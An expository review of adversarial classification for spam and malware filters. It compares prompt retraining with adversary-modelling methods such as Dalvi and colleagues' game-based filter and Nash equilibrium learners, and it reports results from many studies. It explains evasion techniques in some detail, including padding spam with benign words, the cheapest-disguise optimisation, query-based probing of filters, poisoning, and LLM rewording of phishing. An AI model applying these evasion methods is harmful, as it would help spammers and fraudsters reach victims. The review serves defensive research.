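# Retraining or modelling the adversary: two ways to keep security classifiers working

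## The problem and the two answers

Spam filters, fraud detectors, malware scanners and the safeguards around language models are all classifiers, programs that assign each input to a class such as spam or legitimate. Unlike classifiers of galaxies or birdsong, they receive some of their inputs from people who want them to fail and who change what they send until it gets through. Developers have two broad answers. One is to keep an ordinary learning method and retrain the classifier on new attacks as they appear, usually with people adding measurements designed to detect the latest trick. The other is to describe what the attacker wants and can do, and to train the classifier against that description, in the hope that it will stop attacks nobody has sent yet.

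An email spam filter contains every part of the problem in a form that is easy to follow.

### How a filter learns

Training begins with old mail that people have sorted into spam and legitimate. The developer turns each message into a list of features, which are measured properties such as whether the word "mortgage" occurs in it. A learning method then works out how strongly each feature points to one class or the other. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, did this with naive Bayes, a method that treats the features as separate pieces of evidence. It starts from the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio per feature. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

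log [P(spam given x) / P(legitimate given x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ given spam) / P(xᵢ given legitimate)]

Here x is the message and xᵢ is the value of its i-th feature. In a made-up example where "mortgage" occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, its presence multiplies the odds of spam by 20. A word with the opposite frequencies divides the odds by 20.

The filter also needs a cut-off, and the right one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false negative is an attack that gets through, here a spam message in the inbox. A false positive is a legitimate input that the classifier blocks. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes a false negative as a slight irritation, but says a false positive may mean losing an important message without a trace. If correct decisions do no harm, the rule that does the least harm on average is to block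 a message when its odds of being spam exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only when its probability of being spam exceeded 99.9%, which treats losing one legitimate message as 999 times as bad as letting one spam message through. Fawcett points out that only the user knows this ratio. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to rank filters, since a defence can catch more spam by blocking more of everything.

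People can also add features by hand. Sahami and colleagues supplemented the words in each message with about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other features, including the type of the sender's internet domain, whether the message arrived at night, and how much of the subject line was punctuation. They came up with most of the 20 in one short brainstorming meeting. They tested the filter on 251 messages that had all arrived later than the training mail, a practice known as time-aware evaluation. The published percentages work out to 10 of 175 spam messages missed and 5 of 76 legitimate ones wrongly blocked when the filter used words alone. With all the added features, it missed 3 and wrongly blocked none. The test was small, but nearly all the improvement came with the 20 or so other features rather than the phrases.

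All of this arithmetic assumes that the data a model is used on follow the same distribution as its training data, an assumption that *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) states at the outset. The factor of 20 for "mortgage" is useful only while spammers keep writing "mortgage" and other people mostly don't.

### What the spammer changes

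Mail changes for many reasons that have nothing to do with filters. Cerqueira and colleagues define concept drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so it covers a shift in the share of spam as well as a shift in its wording. Fawcett found both in mail from 2002. Combining one person's spam with another's legitimate mail, he estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. The words "nigeria" and "lagos" appeared suddenly in the spam in one week of spring with a money-transfer scam, and "christmas" appeared around the holiday. Text messages drift too. *SpamDam* (2024) sorted spam texts by the quarter in which they appeared, found that classifiers performed worse on later quarters, and recommended constant retraining on fresh examples.

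Spam also changes because spammers try to evade filters. Fawcett recounts that once filters checked for words such as "viagra", spammers began writing "v.ia.g.ra" and putting invisible formatting codes in the middle of words. Some filters then stripped out the punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary English words. The formula above shows why padding works. Suppose a message has odds of 8,000 to 1 of being spam, well over the 999 to 1 that the filter needs to block it. Adding two words that each divide the odds by 20 lowers them to 20 to 1, so the filter delivers the message with its sales pitch unchanged.

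This part of the change, the adversarial response, happens because of the classifier and depends on what it blocks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that learners built for concept drift let the source of the data change over time but do not let that change depend on the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish adversarial drift by three features: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. A developer who deploys a different filter will therefore face different attacks, and so has some influence over future attacks.

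In a real inbox the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an experiment in which rewording by language models substantially lowered detection by Gmail's filter, Apache SpamAssassin and Proofpoint. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites another in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on messages that ChatGPT had written. A spammer who uses a language model because it is cheaper than a copywriter contributes to ordinary drift, while one who has the model reword a message until it passes is responding to the filter. Both could send the same message, word for word, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which kind of spammer caused it. The difference appears only when the filter changes, because then only the second spammer has a reason to reword the message again.

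The attacks described so far are evasion, in which the attacker changes a malicious input so that a trained classifier passes it. In poisoning, the attacker influences the data that the classifier learns from, so that the trained classifier makes errors. The taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment. Padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail can serve either purpose. In evasion, the padding exploits what the filter has already learned about those words. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2018), describes a poisoning attack in which spammers let the filter train on the padded messages as spam. The filter comes to count those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. Only a filter that keeps learning from incoming mail is open to this kind of poisoning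 after its launch.

### Three practices, two of them called retraining

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues saw "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction" as the only remedy for a classifier that attackers had beaten. Three practices have since replaced much of that manual work, and their names are easy to confuse.

**Retraining on observed attacks** means collecting recent mail, having people label it, and fitting the same ordinary learner again. This doesn't require anyone to explain why the spam changed or guess what will come next. The drawback is delay, since an attack has to arrive before anyone can label it, and labelling takes time. Cerqueira and colleagues note that when this delay is long, developers cannot measure the error rate directly and have to rely on indirect signs of trouble, such as a shift in the features. If spammers respond to each new filter, repeated retraining may or may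 not settle. If it does, it reaches a stable point, where the classifier is already the best fit to the data its own deployment brings about, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

In **retraining on simulated attacks**, a program alters known spam until the current filter passes it, then adds the altered copies to the training data with the label "spam". The developer fits the filter again and repeats the cycle. Adversarial training, common with neural networks, is the best-known form. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) presents a version that works with any learning algorithm without modifying it. Unlike ordinary retraining with extra data, this practice needs an adversary model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and costs. These assumptions set the program's rules for which changes a spammer can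 make and how far the spammer will go.

**Solving a game** builds the adversary model directly into the mathematics. The developer assigns payoffs to both sides, such as what the spammer gains from a delivered message and loses with each alteration, and computes the classifier that performs best against the spammer's best response. Some methods look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. Biggio and Roli report that the more rigorous of these methods have formal conditions under which an equilibrium exists and is unique. They add that the proofs assume each player knows everything about the other, and that real attackers may not have the objectives the game assumes.

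Retraining on observed attacks is the only one of the three methods that does not use an adversary model. The other two are forms of adversary-aware learning, the general term for any training method that uses such a model. They can prepare a classifier before an attack arrives, but how well they do so depends on how accurately the model predicts the attack. A simulator that misspells words and inserts harmless ones prepares a spam filter for those tactics, but Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting the whole message inside an image, where a filter that reads only text cannot detect it.

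Image spam also shows why hand-engineered features should be treated as a separate category. Defenders first matched known spam images and used character recognition to extract the text. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, and developers responded by training classifiers on low-level visual features. More training on word counts would have achieved little against messages whose words were inside an image. Sethi and Kantardzic describe the limiting case, in which attacks match legitimate inputs on every feature the classifier measures. Retraining on the same features then cannot separate the two classes, so a new feature is needed. Simulated attacks and games have the same limit because they use the same features. A good new feature can improve a filter under any of the three practices, so an experiment that gives new features to only one side tests the features rather than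 the practices.

### What a fair comparison requires

Given the same data, people and computing budget, when does modelling the adversary reduce the harm from attacks more than promptly retraining the classifier on the attacks that appear?

Many impressive results do not show whether modelling the adversary works better than retraining, because they use a classifier that was never retrained as the baseline. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) cites an experiment in which a naive Bayes classifier of this kind fell from 97% to 75% accuracy over four years while a game-based one stayed above 95%. For its own tests, the paper aims to compare against a regularly retrained classifier, which is a stronger baseline. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), retraining whenever a detector signalled drift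 was far more accurate than never retraining, and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule. An adversary-aware method that beats a classifier that is never retrained may therefore do no better than monthly retraining.

A fair test therefore gives both approaches the same features, labels and computing time, retrains the ordinary learner as promptly as labels allow, and scores both on later data. It counts false positives as well as missed attacks, and includes periods without any attack. The attacker must also adapt to each classifier separately. Biggio and Roli describe a case from 2013 in which the developers of a detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of samples against a nonlinear classifier. But that attack was suited to linear classifiers, and later attacks designed for nonlinear ones broke the same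 kind of detector.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, come close to this standard with Android malware, where attackers pad malicious apps with code from harmless ones, as spammers pad their messages. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with labels for the 400 new apps the detector was least certain about. The test ran for 30 months, to December 2024. Two of their detectors differ only in that the second is constrained so that adding features to an app can never lower its malware score. This constraint builds an adversary model (attackers add material and remove nothing) into the classifier, without simulated attacks or a game. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct; 100 is perfect.

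| Detector, updated monthly | No attacker | Attacked apps enter retraining | Attacker also avoids selection for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 48.1 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| With the constraint | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

When retraining left out the attacked apps, an attacker with full knowledge of the unconstrained detector could disguise about 96% of the malware it would have caught. Adding those apps to the monthly updates cut the figure to about 25%. Prompt retraining thus gave most of the protection that the constraint gives, and the two detectors performed almost equally well. The constrained detector did clearly better only against an attacker who also kept the disguised apps from reaching the analysts, and it scored almost ten points lower when there was no attack.

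Retraining did not work for every learner, however. DREBIN, a linear detector from 2014, scored zero under attack even when its training data included the attacked apps. The experiment's attacker disguises every malicious app, which few real populations of attackers would manage, but never deletes or obfuscates code. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that both are feasible but leave them out of scope, and the constraint does not guarantee protection against either.

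## A spam filter that anticipates the spammer

The constrained Android detector relies on a single assumption about its attackers, whereas Dalvi and colleagues had used a much fuller adversary model in 2004. Their spammer has a budget, knows the filter's weight for every word, and picks the cheapest change that gets a message delivered. Their filter computes which messages such a spammer would send and blocks them before anyone has labelled an altered message.

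### What each side gains and pays

The game has two players. The developer chooses a classifier C, and the spammer chooses a rule A that turns each spam message x into an altered version A(x). Legitimate senders do not play, so A leaves their mail alone. Each player's utility is an average over all incoming mail, where y is the true class of a message:

Developer: Σ P(x, y) [payoff to the developer from verdict C(A(x)) when the truth is y − cost of measuring the features]

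Spammer: Σ P(x, y) [payoff to the spammer from verdict C(A(x)) when the truth is y − W(x, A(x))]

W is the total cost of the alterations, including lost sales, since a message altered too much no longer sells the product. The cost of measuring words is almost zero, so it is left out for spam. In the experiments, the developer earned 1 for every correct classification, lost 1 for every spam message let through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate message blocked. The spammer earned 20 for every spam message delivered and nothing for one blocked.

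Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium here. Dalvi and colleagues showed that one exists when every alteration either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side knows. In general the search is infeasible, because n yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ possible messages, and the number of ways to sort those messages into two classes is exponential in 2ⁿ. Equilibrium play also assumes an opponent who never makes a mistake. Later researchers restricted the game until they could compute an equilibrium, and tested some of the resulting filters on real mail from a later period. Dalvi and colleagues instead let the players move in turn. The developer trains an ordinary filter on untouched mail, the spammer finds the best disguise against it, and the developer replies with the best filter against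 that disguise.

### The cheapest disguise

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes. Because correct verdicts now have positive value too, a false-positive penalty of 10 sets its threshold at odds of (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, and a penalty of 1,000 sets it at 500.5. A message's gap is its log odds of being spam minus the log of the threshold, so the filter blocks every message with a positive gap.

The spammer has to bring the gap down to zero or below as cheaply as possible. For each feature i and each new value v, let d(i,v) be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. Let w(i,v) be the cost of the change and g(i,v) the amount by which it lowers the log odds. The spammer's problem is then an integer program, an optimisation in which the unknowns must be whole numbers:

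minimise Σ w(i,v) d(i,v)

subject to Σ g(i,v) d(i,v) ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value per feature

If the minimum cost is less than the gain from delivery, the spammer sends the disguised message. Otherwise the original goes out unchanged.

For example, a message might have a gap of 3.0, with three words that lower it by 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 at a cost of one unit each. The two strongest words together lower the gap by only 2.7, so the spammer needs all three, which lower it by 3.5 at a total cost of 3. The spammer uses this disguise only if delivery is worth more than 3.

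When all words cost the same, adding the strongest first gives the lowest-cost disguise. When costs differ, starting with the word that lowers the gap most per unit of cost can fail. Suppose a fourth word lowers the gap by 3.1 and costs 2.5. The first word has the better ratio (1.5 against 1.24), so a spammer following this rule adds it first but still needs the fourth, for a total cost of 3.5. The fourth word alone would have been enough. This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues get an approximate answer quickly by rounding the log odds to whole steps and working out, one feature at a time, the lowest-cost way to cover each number of steps.

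### The filter's reply

The developer now has to classify mail that the spammer has altered. The share of spam is the same as before, and so is the legitimate mail. Only one quantity in the naive Bayes formula is wrong, the probability of seeing a message x′ given that it is spam. The corrected value adds up the probabilities of every original that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ given spam) = Σ P(x given spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

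The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have sent it unchanged, either because the ordinary filter already delivers it or because disguising it would not be worthwhile. The new filter uses the corrected probability and otherwise decides as the ordinary filter does.

Suppose the sales pitch from the example arrives with all three words added, and the spammer had no other words to choose from. The message's ordinary gap is 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the ordinary filter delivers it. The spammer could have started from the bare pitch, or from a version that already contained one or two of the words, because in each case the easiest disguise is to add the missing ones. Counting the received message x′ itself, there are eight possible originals. If each word occurs independently in 5% of untouched spam, only one in 8,000 messages with this pitch would contain all three by chance. The corrected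 probability is therefore 8,000 times the old one. This adds about 9.0, the natural logarithm of 8,000, to the gap, raising it to 8.5, so the new filter blocks the message.

A legitimate message with the same three words usually still passes the filter. If its gap would be negative even without them, a spammer would not have needed to add them, so the sum contains only the message itself.

Real messages have too many possible originals to check one by one. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a word can be part of a disguise that takes the least effort only if removing that word alone would push the message back above the threshold. Adding up the probabilities of just the originals that differ by one such word gives a lower bound on the part of the sum that comes from disguised messages. In the example there are three of these originals, each 19 times as probable as x′, so the bound multiplies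 the old probability by 58 instead of 8,000. That still adds 4.1 to the gap, enough to block the message. The lower bound worked well in the experiments, where the filter took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

### Results on one mailing list

Ling-Spam is a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer three methods. The first was to add up to 20 words at one unit each. The second priced added words by length, which allowed up to 200 characters. The third replaced words with synonyms from a lexical database, again at one unit each. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

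| Spammer's method | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When spammers added words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the adversary-aware filter performed almost as well as the ordinary one had before tampering. Synonyms fooled the ordinary filter less often but were harder for the adversary-aware filter to counter. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made both filters less likely to flag messages as spam, but the pattern stayed the same. The ordinary filter missed 165 messages before tampering and all 481 after words were added, while the adversary-aware filter missed 164 after the same change.

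The spammer in this test has exactly the costs and permitted changes that the filter's formula assumes, so the results show what the method can do when its adversary model is exactly right. Dalvi and colleagues split the mail into ten parts and tested on each in turn, so the results don't show how the filter would do on later mail. As a rough check on ordinary drift, they trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a second collection, leaving aside the difference in the share of spam between the two collections. Both filters did only slightly worse than when trained on the second collection.

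False positives also fell, from 2 to 0 when the spammer added words and from 2 to 1 when the spammer swapped synonyms. They fell because the formula assumes that a spammer always makes the best move. If a message has a positive gap but a spammer could have disguised it within the budget, the formula assigns it zero probability of being spam, since a spammer would have disguised it. The filter therefore delivers legitimate messages that happen to look like spam, but it also delivers real spam that the sender didn't bother to disguise. The ordinary filter caught 387 of the untouched spam messages, and all 387 could be disguised within the budget. Taken literally, the formula would deliver every one of them if the spammer sent them unaltered.

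### A game that never settles

Dalvi and colleagues then ran repeated rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words to disguise spam. In each round, the spammer fits a naive Bayes model to the current filter's verdicts and alters the original spam to fool that model. The developer classifies the altered mail with the adversary-aware method, then fits a new naive Bayes model to that mail, using the method's verdicts as labels. The next round is based on this new model.

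The game never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values. Once spam was full of one set of harmless words, the next model stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer switched to others. The first set then disappeared from spam, the following model treated those words as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them. Each model was trained only on the latest round. Keeping older mail in the training data might have damped the swings, but Dalvi and colleagues did not try it. Whether retraining settles depends on conditions identified in later theoretical work. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, computed the equilibria of a related game in which both sides adapt fully, and found that the defender has to choose between classifiers at random.

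In every round, the adversary-aware filter clearly beat the naive Bayes model from the round before, which was out of date. When Dalvi and colleagues refitted naive Bayes to the current round's altered mail, it did about as well as the adversary-aware filter. Modelling the spammer therefore gave the developer a head start of one round. How much that helps depends on how long a round lasts. If people can label a new kind of spam within an hour and each campaign runs for a month, the head start blocks an extra hour's worth of spam per campaign.

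The result does not prove that ordinary retraining would have kept up on its own, because the refitted model got its labels from the adversary-aware filter. An ordinary filter that misses every altered message cannot supply those labels, so people would have to. Dalvi and colleagues also do not say which messages they used for the comparison. If they used the ones the refitted model had just learned from, its score overstates how well it would do on new messages.

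### How the spammer learns the filter

The calculation assumes that each side knows everything about the other, including the probabilities the filter has learned for every word. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed that the spammer learns about the filter through experiments instead of having inside knowledge. Their spammer has one message that the filter blocks, one that it delivers, and an account for sending test messages. Each test reveals only whether the filter blocks that message. The spammer tries to find a deliverable message close to the ideal sales pitch without sending an impractical number of tests, which does not require reconstructing the filter.

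The procedure is short for linear filters, such as naive Bayes, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are yes-or-no and equally costly to change, the spammer starts from a message that gets through and lists every way it differs from the ideal pitch. The spammer undoes each difference the message doesn't need to get through, then tries replacing any two differences with one new one, and repeats both steps until neither shortens the list. Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting message has at most twice as many differences as the best possible disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many existed, its most helpful difference would do more to get the message through than the two least helpful ones in the current message combined, and the procedure would already have made that replacement. For features that vary continuously, a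 different procedure gets as close to the minimum cost as the spammer likes.

Lowd and Meek tried the attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. The spammer knew only lists of English words, a small part of the filters' 290,000 features. The search failed to start in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other filter. When it did start, more than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. Most of the effort went into testing. Against naive Bayes, the spammer had to send a median of about 261,000 test messages with a 23,000-word dictionary, or about 25,000 with the 1,000 most common words. Assuming that the spammer knows everything about the filter is therefore an exaggeration, but a patient spammer with a test account can do nearly as well without that knowledge.

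That patience helps the spammer only if the filter stays the same. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether knowing how to defeat today's filter would be any use tomorrow, and they tested this in a companion paper that year, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They first measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes. A spammer needed 112 words chosen without any tests, 59 after about 3,000 tests, or 29 after about 62,000.

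They then retrained the filters. Their 10,000 test messages came from the first week of May 2004, later than all the training mail. They padded the spam in half of them, added that half to the training data with extra weight, and tested on the other half. Before retraining, padding from the quickly found word list got 62.5% of the previously blocked spam past naive Bayes, and padding from the more carefully chosen list got 87.2% past it. After retraining, naive Bayes blocked slightly more padded spam than it had unpadded spam before the attack. The second filter, which had let through over 99% of the spam it previously blocked, also recovered almost completely.

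Lowd and Meek called frequent retraining "the only one we have found to be effective" among the defences they considered. But they tested only a single round, in which the spammer kept using the old word list and never searched for a new one against the retrained filter. The correct labels were available at once, and Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight that worked best on the test data. They also never ran Dalvi and colleagues' filter, although they doubted that it would work against realistic spammers. Still, both their result and the refit in the repeated game show that one prompt round of retraining can repair nearly all the damage from padding. The remaining argument for anticipating the spammer is that it may catch spam that arrives before that round.

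### A spammer who expects the reply

The spammer in the 2004 calculation also believes that the filter is ordinary naive Bayes and stops adding words as soon as the message would get past it. The adversary-aware filter relies on the spammer stopping there. Suppose the spammer in the small example adds five weaker words as well, each lowering the gap by 0.25. The ordinary gap is now −1.75, and it would stay below zero if any one of the added words were removed, even the strongest. A spammer minimising cost would have stopped earlier, so under the formula no original could have led to this message. The corrected probability is therefore the same as the ordinary one, and the filter delivers the spam. The extra words raise the cost of the disguise from 3 units to 8, which is still well below the 20 units that delivery is worth to the spammer.

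The repeated game only partly relaxes this assumption. Its spammer learns from the adversary-aware filter's verdicts, but still uses naive Bayes to approximate that filter and still chooses the disguise that takes the least effort. Dalvi and colleagues left the spammer's best strategy against an adversary-aware filter as an open problem.

They also assume that no spammer has tampered with the first training set, because the sum requires the probabilities of undisguised spam. By 2004 undisguised spam was already hard to find. In the Hotmail data, Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, and they attributed this to the many spammers who were already padding their mail that way. A developer who trained on that mail would be treating disguised spam as if it were undisguised.

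### When the developer has to guess

The assumption that the developer knows what spammers earn and what their alterations cost may be harder to defend than the assumption about what spammers know, because spammers have good reason to hide this information. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, make this objection to most of the game-based work that followed Dalvi and colleagues. Their alternative is adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender uses probabilities to describe whatever is unknown about the attacker.

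Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied this to the 2004 game. The filter's sum now gives each possible original a weight:

P_A(x′ given spam) = Σ P(spammer turns x into x′) × P(x given spam)

In the original version, every weight is either 1 or 0, because the developer knows exactly what the spammer would do. Here the developer estimates the weights by simulation. A program randomly draws a spammer's gains, costs and appetite for risk, then finds that spammer's best alteration of x. After 1,000 draws, the weight is the share of simulated spammers who produced x′.

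The hardest thing for the developer to guess is how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to block a given message. That depends on what the spammer believes about the developer, which depends on what the spammer thinks the developer believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by centring the guess on the filter's own estimate of the probability that the message is spam and allowing some uncertainty around it.

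On a collection of 4,601 emails, a spammer who could add only one word to each message got 50% of spam past ordinary naive Bayes and 18% past the new filter. On Ling-Spam, with two added words, the ordinary filter missed all the spam and the new one missed 5.7%. The 2004 result was 93 misses out of 481 (19%), but the 2004 filters wrongly blocked at most 2 of 2,412 legitimate messages, while both of these filters blocked about 4% of legitimate mail.

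Naveiro and colleagues also tested what happens when the developer misjudges the spammer. They compared their filter with one that treats the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked as known, then moved the real estimate away from the assumed one. When the assumption was nearly right, the two filters performed alike, and allowing for too much uncertainty reduced accuracy. When it was further off, the filter with fixed assumptions lost more accuracy, while theirs stayed above 87% throughout. This is good evidence that using probabilities protects against misjudging the spammer, though the test varied only one of the spammer's characteristics, and all the simulated spammers added words to their messages, the attack the filter was designed for.

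The extra caution takes more computing time because the filter has to run a simulation for every possible original of every message. A spammer who can change any number of n words has 2ⁿ possible manipulations. Naveiro and colleagues made this manageable by limiting the spammer to one or two added words and checking only a sample of the originals.

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of classifier and to more than two classes. They tested it on Windows programs that were trojans, adware, viruses or harmless, with an attacker who could change one of 76 features. The attack cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 68% to 52%, while the new method reached 66% under attack. A simpler defence, which treated every program one change away as an equally likely original, stayed at 52%. Averaging over similar programs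 did not help, so the improvement came from modelling what the attacker wanted.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) is a more recent version of this approach. It treats the attacker as a random process that turns clean inputs into altered ones. Adversarial training is then the special case in which the developer is certain of the attack and keeps a single best model. Inferring the possible originals from an altered input, as the 2004 filter does, took so much computation that Arce and colleagues focused on preparing the model during training instead. They tested the framework on handwritten digits, wine quality and building energy efficiency, so its value against spammers or malware writers is still unknown.

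Rios Insua and colleagues list frequent retraining as a separate defence. But in the spam and malware experiments with adversarial risk analysis, the ordinary classifier trains only once, on clean data without any labelled attacks.

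## Game-based learners tested on later data

Dalvi and colleagues gave up on computing a Nash equilibrium for their spam game because there were too many possible filters to search. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, made the search feasible by restricting both players. The filter must be linear, and the spammer incurs a penalty for each alteration that depends on how far it moves a message from the original. They then tested the equilibrium filters on mail that arrived after the training mail, in some cases years later. The spam came from real spammers, who did not have to behave as the model assumes.

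### A game with one equilibrium

Logistic regression is a standard way to choose the weights of a linear filter, which here blocks a message if its weighted total is positive. It penalises the filter for training messages that land on the wrong side of the line, and also for large weights, which tend to fit accidents of the training data. Brückner and colleagues keep this cost function but apply it to the training messages as the senders would alter them:

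Filter: Σ aᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·x′ᵢ)) + (r/2) ‖w‖²

Senders: Σ bᵢ log(1 + exp(w·x′ᵢ)) + (s/2n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here w is the list of weights, xᵢ is one of the n training messages, x′ᵢ is its altered version, and yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The factors aᵢ and bᵢ set how much each message matters to each player, and each set adds up to 1. The penalty on large weights is r, and the penalty on altering messages is s.

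The senders' first term rises with a message's score whether or not the message is spam, because this player represents everyone who sends mail, and legitimate senders also lose when a filter blocks them. At the equilibrium, though, legitimate senders barely change their messages. On mail from an email provider, the computed changes came to fewer than two words per legitimate message and about 54 per spam message.

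The attacker's and defender's interests conflict but aren't exact opposites. Many earlier methods assumed that the attacker wants to harm the classifier as much as possible. Brückner and colleagues consider this assumption too pessimistic, because a criminal who profits from stolen account details doesn't gain exactly what the email provider loses.

Both players move at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The Nash logistic regression is the filter's strategy at equilibrium. The Nash support vector machine comes from the same game, but its penalty for errors is a smoothed version of the one used in the support vector machine (SVM), another standard linear learner.

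If the game had several equilibria, the filter might prepare for one while the spammers played another, and the outcome could be arbitrarily bad for either side. Brückner and colleagues proved that the Nash logistic regression has exactly one equilibrium when

r × s ≥ n Σ aᵢbᵢ

If every message matters equally, the right-hand side is 1, so r must be at least 1/s. The easier it is to alter messages, the more firmly the developer has to hold down the filter's weights. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In trials from random starting points, the algorithms still reached a single equilibrium when the product was a quarter of the required value. With larger shortfalls, some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria.

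The theorem doesn't establish whether spammers play the game it describes, and Brückner and colleagues accept that its assumptions of full knowledge, rational play and simultaneous moves don't fit every application. For example, if a spammer can test the filter before writing, as Lowd and Meek's could, the filter moves first. Brückner and colleagues also note that a learner that can add each attack to its training data and update is playing a repeated game, whereas they model a single round.

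### The cost of preparing for an attack

Before turning to real spammers, Brückner and colleagues tested the filters against a simulated spammer who follows the model. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and computed the spammer's equilibrium alterations from a separate sample of the same size. The scores below are F-measures (F1 on a scale where 1 is perfect), averaged over 100 repetitions.

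| Mail collection | No attack: ordinary | No attack: Nash | Modelled attack: ordinary | Modelled attack: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007, a public research collection | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash logistic regression gives up some performance when there is no attack in exchange for better performance under attack, and the size of this tradeoff depends on the data. On the provider's mail it loses 0.033 without an attack and gains 0.013 with one, so it helps on balance only if the attack is present more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists it loses 0.003 and gains 0.018, so an attack one-seventh of the time is enough to justify using it. The Nash SVM lost less on the provider's mail, giving up 0.016 without an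 attack and gaining 0.011 with one.

### Twenty later periods

For the main test, Brückner and colleagues sorted each collection by date and trained 20 versions of each filter, each on a different sample of 400 messages from the oldest part. They divided the later mail into 20 successive periods and scored every filter on each one. The provider's mail covered June 2007 to April 2010, the mailing lists 1999 to 2006, the researchers' own mail 2005 to 2010, and TREC 2007 only about three months.

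That gives 80 comparisons between any two methods. The Nash SVM did significantly better than the ordinary SVM in 65 of them and significantly worse in 2. Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression 59 times and lost 5. At the 5% significance threshold, chance would produce about four significant differences in 80, split between the two methods. The comparisons within a collection aren't independent, since the same trained filters are tested on every period, but chance is still unlikely to explain results this lopsided.

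Modelling the adversary did not always help. An SVM designed for the worst case, in which the spammer deletes up to 25 of the most useful words from each message, lost to the ordinary SVM 30 times and beat it 20 times. Modelling a spammer with limited aims and rising costs worked better on this mail than modelling one who tries to do as much damage as possible.

The spammers of 2007 to 2010 were trying to get past real providers' filters and never saw the ones in the experiment. Their mail therefore contains ordinary drift and responses to other filters, but no response to the Nash SVM. The 65 wins are good evidence that an equilibrium filter works better on later mail than an ordinary one trained on the same earlier mail. They don't show how well it would work once spammers began trying to evade it.

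### The limits of the advantage

On TREC 2007 the methods performed about equally, with the Nash SVM slightly ahead. Brückner and colleagues believe that the training and test mail in such a short collection are almost identical in distribution, so an adversary model has little to correct. The advantage also shrank as they increased the training set from 50 messages towards 3,200, and they concluded that it is greatest for small and medium samples. Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters learned from 500,000 messages, so a large provider has far more training data than the samples on which the equilibrium filters did best.

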